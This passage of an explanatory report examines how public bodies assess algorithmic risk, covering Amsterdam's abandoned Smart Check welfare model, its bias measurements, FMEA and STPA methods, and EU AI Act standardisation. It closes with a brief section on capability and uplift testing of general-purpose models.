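According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the institute based this process on existing research and 20 interviews, and warned that such assessments were largely untested in the public sector. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes a trial involving a database of Covid-19 chest images. No results seem to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the committee ever refused anyone because of an assessment.

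Data & Society has described the fears that participants raised in its first three participatory pilots in the United States, but it too does not appear to have reported whether the city of San José or the chatbots' developers changed anything in response. It now lists seven projects, including a community-led assessment of data centres and one in which workers collect data on algorithmic wage discrimination.

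### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam assessed and tested a welfare model called Smart Check, then abandoned it. The case is unusually well documented. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation, available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the same year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over this in 2021. With Smart Check, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from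 debt collection.

The city trained a readable model on 3,400 past investigations. The city also carried out a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and the same Utrecht rights assessment that the 15 pilots later used. It consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the plan. City staff first showed it the plan in autumn 2021, and its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and remove age. In March 2022 the council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to stop altogether, but the city went ahead.

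In May 2022 the city found that its first model was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
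| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases merited investigation. With base rates that far apart, no realistic model could have equalised all four measures. The city focused on the second measure.

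It then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for cases that did not merit investigation. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and errors.

The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew. The disadvantage for full-time parents also grew. The model already flagged them wrongly more often than other people, and the city had not tested for bias against them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model that looked fair to migrants overall could still discriminate against migrant women.

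The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the 2023 pilot. The model flagged too many people, and its bias had reversed, so it was now biased against women and Dutch citizens. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding cases that merited investigation. Staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

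The city stopped Smart Check because staff measured its results on live applications and a politician would have had to defend them, not because of the assessments. The assessments may have helped by committing the city to close monitoring, but after the childcare scandal the city might have monitored the model closely anyway. The Participation Council changed some of the inputs but had to wait 20 months for the city to stop the project.

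It is also unclear whether stopping the pilot prevented any harm. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and the city's earlier analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two at that stage. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

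### Who does the assessing?

Organisations that want to use or sell the system carry out most assessments. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that regulators can't easily avoid relying on developers, who have the necessary information, but that companies' incentives may undermine the assessment. A company may look hardest for problems that are cheap to fix.

Outside reviewers can help, though their role is often narrow. The Canadian peer reviewers mainly examined how the department had built its model and paid little attention to how officers made decisions. The Dutch pilots had outside moderators, who guided the discussion but had no power over the result. The NHS proposal gives outsiders more power, since the committee could withhold the images, but it is hard to judge because no results have been published. New York's weakly enforced audits suggest that hiring an outsider is not enough.

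### What counts as an impact?

Watkins, Metcalf and colleagues argue that the design of an assessment determines which harms an institution will recognise and who has to deal with them. The visa case supports this, since only 9 of the 65 risk questions in Canada's form ask for a long answer, which leaves little room to explain why a delay matters. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* adds that people can misread scores from such tools and create new risks.

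Canada could add a question about waiting, but its standard questions would still not cover the next unexpected harm. Open discussions like Data & Society's might identify it, but their results are hard to compare between systems. A department could therefore keep the standard questions and also publish the concerns that did not fit them, with its response to each.

### Does the assessment come too late?

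Most organisations have already decided to automate by the time they do an assessment. Amsterdam had worked on Smart Check for about two years before it consulted the Participation Council. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges US states to ask first whether they should use AI at all. It says a few states have adopted decision-making processes for certain systems, but that too many leaders go straight to deciding how to use the technology.

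Some software developers in the Dutch pilots raised the opposite problem, that nobody can answer many of the questions early in a project. Doing the assessment in two rounds, as Canada requires, would address both concerns, since departments could consider whether to automate at all in the first round and use measured error rates in the second. But there is no good evidence on whether the first round leads departments to drop more projects.

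De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam instead use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. A team that has already chosen to look for fraud has little reason to consider this use.

### Can the people consulted change the decision?

Consultation has little effect if officials can ignore what people tell them. Watkins and colleagues distinguish public participation from accountability to the public, and Amsterdam had much more participation than accountability. Even the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

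Welfare recipients could have a veto, but Smart Check's project manager thought the Participation Council would never have approved any version. Supporters of a veto might see that as a reason to respect the refusal, but a veto would let 15 unelected people block a policy that might benefit other applicants. A more modest rule would require the city to answer each objection in writing and get the elected council's approval before a pilot. It is hard to find an AI project that has tested either rule. The NHS process would have sent the workshop's findings to a committee with the power to refuse, but the participants would not have had a veto.

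### Can outsiders use the results?

Publishing an assessment does little for people who can't understand it or act on it. The visa applicants could look up the department's answers online and still not know how much money was enough. Das, Tessono and colleagues similarly argue that Canada's AI register makes systems visible without giving people a way to contest them.

Amsterdam went further by giving journalists the model and its code. Privacy law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports suggests this could become a template for auditing public algorithms. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The tests took eight months, longer than any single claimant could spend on them, but a claimants'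 organisation with some technical help could do the same.

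## How do the three tools fit into established risk-assessment methods?

The established risk-assessment methods used by engineers, banks and regulators all require finding out what could go wrong, how bad it would be, how often it would happen, and whether anybody would notice in time. Impact assessments mostly supply the list of harms and their severity. Fairness tests estimate how often a harm occurs and to whom. Explanation tests and user studies help assess whether people will catch an error before it does damage.

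### ISO 31000 and the NIST framework

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing any kind of risk, from fires to currency losses, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts it to AI, but neither contains a formula. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, divides similar work into four functions that match the ISO scheme only roughly. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's setting and possible harms, "measure" covers the testing, and "manage" covers the response.

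| ISO 31000 step | Closest NIST function | Tool that helps most | In the imagined city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context and criteria | Govern, map | Impact assessment | False positive rate of no more than 5% |
| Identify risks | Map | Impact assessment | Unpaid rent during a wrongful check |
| Analyse them | Measure | Fairness tests, explanation tests, user studies | Rates of 18% and 8%; officials catch 30% of mistaken flags |
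| Evaluate them | Manage | None | Both rates exceed the limit |
| Treat them | Manage | Impact assessment, then new tests | Keep paying claimants, remove address history |
| Monitor | Measure, manage | Repeated fairness tests | Monthly error rates |

No tool does the evaluation, because a person has to decide what the city will accept.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, but the definition does not specify whose objectives count. If the city's objective is to save money, a wrongful check on a claimant who never complains hardly counts as a risk. An impact assessment corrects this by starting with the people affected, so the city should complete one before it fills in a corporate risk register.

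Version 1.0 of NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it is unclear how much of that the revised version will keep. A city that relies on the framework should write its own fairness limits into its policy.

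### A failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method for finding the weak points of a machine or process. Analysts list the steps of the process and the ways each could fail. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means hardest to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number", and the team works on the highest numbers first. (One published account for AI practitioners, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, prints the detection scale the other way round, which would make a well-guarded failure look worse than an unguarded one.)

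One row of the city's analysis might look like this.

| | Entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The model flags a foreign-born claimant whose claim is correct | |
| Effect | Up to three weeks without money, unpaid rent | Severity 8 |
| Cause | Address history acts as a proxy for birthplace | Occurrence 6 |
| Control | An official reviews the flag and can restore payment | Detection 4 |
| Product | 8 × 6 × 4 | 192 |

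The severity rating comes from the impact assessment, in which claimants described what happens when payments stop. The occurrence rating is 6 because the fairness test found a false positive rate of 18% for foreign-born claimants, and the city's own scale assigns a 6 to rates from 10% to 20%. The team guessed the detection rating, reasoning that an official looks at every flag and would notice most of the mistaken ones.

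In the user study, officials who saw the supplier's reasons missed 84 of 120 mistaken flags, so the team raises the detection score from 4 to 8 and the product becomes 384. The model is the same, but the city's belief about its main safeguard has changed. An FMEA is useful here because the team had to write that belief down next to the harm the safeguard was supposed to prevent.

The row has another problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether a hazard is any less severe "just because we can detect it". It is less severe if somebody detects it before the harm occurs. But the city stops payment as soon as the model flags a claim, so if officials take two weeks to open a file, the claimant goes two weeks without money even if the official spots every mistake. Detection matters more for a different failure, in which the official wrongly rejects a correct claim,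 and the team should give that failure its own row.

### Why multiplying the ratings is unsound

The ratings are ranks, so a detection rating of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses FMEA to assess quality checks in radiation treatment, acknowledges that statements such as "twice the risk" therefore lack formal validity. Averaging several assessors' ratings isn't justified either.

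The product can be far off, as the city's own figures show. If the team's original 4 meant that officials would miss 20% of mistaken flags, they would miss about 65 of the 324 foreign-born claimants whom the model wrongly flags each year. At the 70% they missed in the study, they would miss about 227. That is 3.5 times as many people, but the product only doubled.

The product also understates the inequality that the fairness test found. Native-born claimants have a false positive rate of 8%, which scores 5 on the city's scale, so the product for their row is 8 × 5 × 8 = 320. The product for foreign-born claimants is only 1.2 times as high, although they are 2.25 times as likely to face a wrongful check.

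Worse, the product can put failures in the wrong order. Compare two more invented rows.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant has to send the same document twice | 3 | 9 | 6 | 162 |
| An official wrongly ends a claimant's benefit | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

The city would fix the duplicate paperwork first. But if it had labelled the worst severity category 15 instead of 10, keeping the same categories in the same order, the wrongful decision would score 210 and rank first. The priorities don't mean much if an arbitrary choice of labels can reverse them.

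Equal products of severity and occurrence ratings can be just as misleading. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on risk assessment in IT security, describes realistic scales on which scenarios with the same score differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. This can happen because each step on a scale often multiplies the harm or frequency. If each step is a tenfold increase, severity 2 with occurrence 10 gives a product of 20, and so does severity 4 with occurrence 5. But the first pair of ratings adds up to 12 and the second to 9, so the first risk is 1,000 times the second. On scales like these, the team should add the ratings instead of multiplying them.

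Defenders of the method say it was never meant to measure risk, and *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) describes the product as a measure of priority that helps a team allocate limited resources. It is hard to dispute that a 900 comes before a 30, but most decisions involve closer scores, and the paperwork example is wrong even as a ranking of priorities. The same source points out that no product can fall between 901 and 999, so the numbers aren't evenly spaced.

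Car makers have partly stopped multiplying risk ratings. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced this method in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity. The four-level grids in the Catalan rights assessment similarly avoid multiplication, but a "high" still can't be treated as twice a "medium", and someone still has to decide where the boundaries between levels lie. Canada's impact score has a version of the original problem because it adds up points for answers that are mostly ranks.

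The city would do better to report counts. Each year the model wrongly flags 324 foreign-born claimants, officials miss about 227 of those mistakes, and a full check takes 21 days. The earlier comparison of delays and lost benefits (900 × 1 = 18 × 50) also used multiplication, but legitimately, because 900 and 18 are numbers of people and the 50 is an explicit judgement that losing the benefit is fifty times as bad as waiting for it. A claimants' organisation could object to that judgement much more easily than to a severity of 8.

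### System-theoretic process analysis

An FMEA starts from parts or steps that fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts instead look for harm that arises when every part works as intended. They first list the losses people want to avoid. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the instructions each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For each instruction, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, or give it at the wrong time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

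| Control action | When it is unsafe | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The city stops payment | Before an official has looked at the claim | Keep paying until an official finds a reason to stop |
| An official lifts a flag | After the rent is due | Review every flag within three days |
| Managers change the threshold | Never, because nobody sends them error rates by group | Report both false positive rates monthly |
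| The supplier retrains the model | On officials' findings that include wrongful rejections | Correct the labels after each successful appeal |

This analysis doesn't require anyone to guess a likelihood or multiply numbers. In it, the 18% rate is feedback that managers should have been getting all along. It seems more useful than the FMEA for the imagined city, because the city's worst problem is timing. The FMEA row obscured that problem by treating the official as a safeguard.

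In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on image generators that professional artists use. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours per stage.

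For data preparation, the FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove foreign-language text also removes new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might not understand artists from those groups. The STPA found the same problem and others that the FMEA missed, such as a responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. A fairness test on the finished model could reveal the effect of that delay, but not that the delay caused it.

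This is encouraging, but it is a demonstration by researchers who favour the approach. None of them had more than ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they reconstructed the development process from interviews and public documents. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that an ordinary brainstorming session would have missed these problems.

In the earlier interview study, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies for their first reactions to the two methods. Most welcomed the structure. They thought FMEA neglected how people interact with a system, and worried that STPA's diagrams would oversimplify social relations. One product manager said the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies might have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Neither method can determine whether a system should exist. The researchers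 give the example of software that classifies people's gender. Safety engineering might make it slightly safer without addressing the objection that the task shouldn't be automated.

### Three other methods, given the same evidence

Data protection assessments, bank model-risk management and safety cases would each turn the city's test results into a different kind of decision.

| Method | What its users would do with the 18%, the 8% and the 30% | Result |
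|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Ask whether scoring every claimant and storing address histories is necessary and proportionate | Changes to the data or the purpose, or a referral to the regulator |
| Bank model-risk management | Have people who didn't build the model repeat the tests and challenge its assumptions | Approval, limits on use, or rejection |
| Safety case | Check whether the results support the claim that the system is acceptably safe | An argument that holds or breaks at a named point |

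European law requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. The city would have to justify processing the data before it discussed error rates. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain an error, so assessors might question why the city scores the other 9,000 people. If the risk remains high despite the city's measures, the city must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing, which gives this assessment more force than most.

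Bank model-risk management comes from lenders' experience with faulty financial models. US regulators set out the approach in guidance in 2011. A bank keeps a list of its models, and a separate team validates each one by examining its design, monitoring its performance, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The team needs enough authority to stop a model. In the city, validators would probably ask early on whether "an official corrected the claim" is sensible to predict, since that label includes people who asked for too little. The method's weakness is that it was developed to protect the bank, so a model that makes money while treating some customers badly could pass unless the validators also count harm to customers or the bank's legal exposure.

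A safety case, used in the nuclear and rail industries, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The city's top claim might be that the model "does not cause serious hardship to people with correct claims". To support it, the city would need to show that few such people get flagged and that officials quickly clear those who are. The fairness test undermines one of these supporting claims and the user study undermines the other. Good average results elsewhere can't make up for this, whereas in a points system they could. The city would have to change the system, for instance by paying people during the check, and then write a new argument. Whoever writes a safety case wants it to succeed and may look for evidence that supports it, so it helps to pay somebody else to look for flaws.

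### From a measurement to a harm

All of these methods depend on measurements of harm, but most existing measures are only indirectly related to it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures meant to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 papers, nearly all in computing. Of these measures, 46% concern fairness and 21% concern transparency.

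They describe a chain of concepts that works well for the imagined city. An *attribute* is an observable property, such as how flags are distributed across groups. A *measure* quantifies it, here as the gap between the two false positive rates. A *criterion* sets the largest acceptable gap. If the gap exceeds that limit, the system is in a hazardous state, or *hazard*, which can lead to a *harm*, such as a family falling behind with its rent.

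Most of the research covers the beginning of this chain. Of the 791 measures, 57% assess the model, 43% assess its output, and 25% assess how people interact with the output (a measure can count more than once). Only 27% have a stated criterion. The researchers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced.

That last result is striking, but the review mainly covers computing papers and stopped collecting them in February 2024. Researchers in other fields have come closer. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues compared a hospital's risk scores with patients' actual illnesses. The city could fill this gap itself at little cost by phoning a random sample of wrongly flagged claimants and asking whether they had missed a rent payment.

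### The EU's risk-management rules

The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for most of the work. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold, but the city's supplier might choose a gap of no more than 3 percentage points between groups' false positive rates.

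Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent them. Providers must also consider what the data are supposed to measure, which could expose a bad label, such as medical cost used as a stand-in for medical need. Because Article 10 concerns data, a provider might try to satisfy it without comparing error rates between groups. The testing duty in Article 9 ought to prevent this, but only if the provider chose a fairness metric.

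CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, decide the details. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has officially recognised can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Davis and Schmidt (2025) object in *Standardised bias?* that lawmakers have in effect handed hard moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mostly technical. They see a risk that the standards will be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems.

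The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they will accept but specifies no acceptable levels. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A provider could set a limit of 20%, measure 18% and pass its own test, though it would have to record the limit in writing, and a regulator might ask about it. The draft borrows from product safety and, unlike ISO 31000, is not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself. It includes annexes on fundamental rights and on ISO 31000.

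A second draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and models. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, this includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under this wording, a supplier could specify address history as a legitimate input and then argue that the resulting gap is not unwanted. The notice's reference to the AI Act may limit this, since the Act is concerned with unlawful discrimination regardless of the specification.

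Neither document is a European standard yet. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German consultation on prEN 18228 as running from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and the German draft edition of prEN 18283 is dated November 2026. To save time, the standards bodies have decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then deal with the comments in the next version. A known flaw could therefore stay in the first version.

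A good result isn't guaranteed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a related draft on quality management did not get enough support in its consultation and drew 1,288 comments.

### Where the methods fit badly

Product-safety methods assume that people will accept a harm if it is rare enough. This assumption works less well for rights than for brakes. Suppose the supplier's next model lowers the overall false positive rate from 10% to 7%, but the rate for foreign-born claimants rises from 18% to 20%. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 900 to 630, a 30% reduction in total risk. But the rate for native-born claimants has dropped to 3.75%, so foreign-born claimants are now more than five times as likely as native-born claimants to face a wrongful check. The city can't excuse this disparity by pointing to the lower total.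 The law does allow some balancing, but courts ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, which is different from asking whether a harm is rare.

Small harms to many people cause the opposite difficulty, because an FMEA rates the severity of a single failure and the share of cases in which it happens, not how many people it affects. A national agency with five million claims and the same error rates would wrongly flag 162,000 foreign-born claimants instead of 324, but the product of the ratings would still be 384.

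Likelihoods are often unknown. The city can measure its false positive rate, but a team assessing a new kind of system may have no evidence to use. One researcher in the interviews by Rismani and colleagues said of some serious concerns that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Entering a 5 for occurrence hides that uncertainty, and a range would be more honest. If occurrence could be anything from 3 to 9, the product in the city's revised row runs from 192 to 576, and the team can see that it needs better evidence before it ranks anything.

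Finally, the provider and the deployer each hold only part of the evidence. The supplier can estimate occurrence from test data, but severity and detection depend on how the city handles a flag. The supplier's Article 9 assessment therefore rests on guesses about what the city will do, unless the two agree to share results. In Barcelona, the deployer lacked evidence instead. Galdón-Clavell found that nobody recorded which candidates the platform's searches left out, so the agency couldn't check whether some groups were less likely to appear.

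### General-purpose models

The three tools cover only part of the risk from general-purpose models. Changing the names in a set of letters can show whether a chatbot treats people differently, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a company's network. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed also doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a system with no defined use, since analysts wouldn't know which steps to list.

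Developers and government institutes use other tests for this. They give a model difficult tasks in areas such as hacking or biology to see what it can do, and have experts try to get around its safeguards. They also measure "uplift", which is how much the model improves what people can do. In a simple uplift study, researchers randomly give half of the participants access to the model. If 30 of 100 people with the model complete a task, and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, though a gap that size in such a small study could be due to chance (z is about 1.6). In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to these evaluations.

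The city can count wrongful flags, but nobody can estimate in the same way how many users will attempt an attack. Developers therefore often set capability thresholds instead, and commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches them. If the city buys a general-purpose model to summarise claimants' letters, it will have to rely mostly on the developer for these tests.
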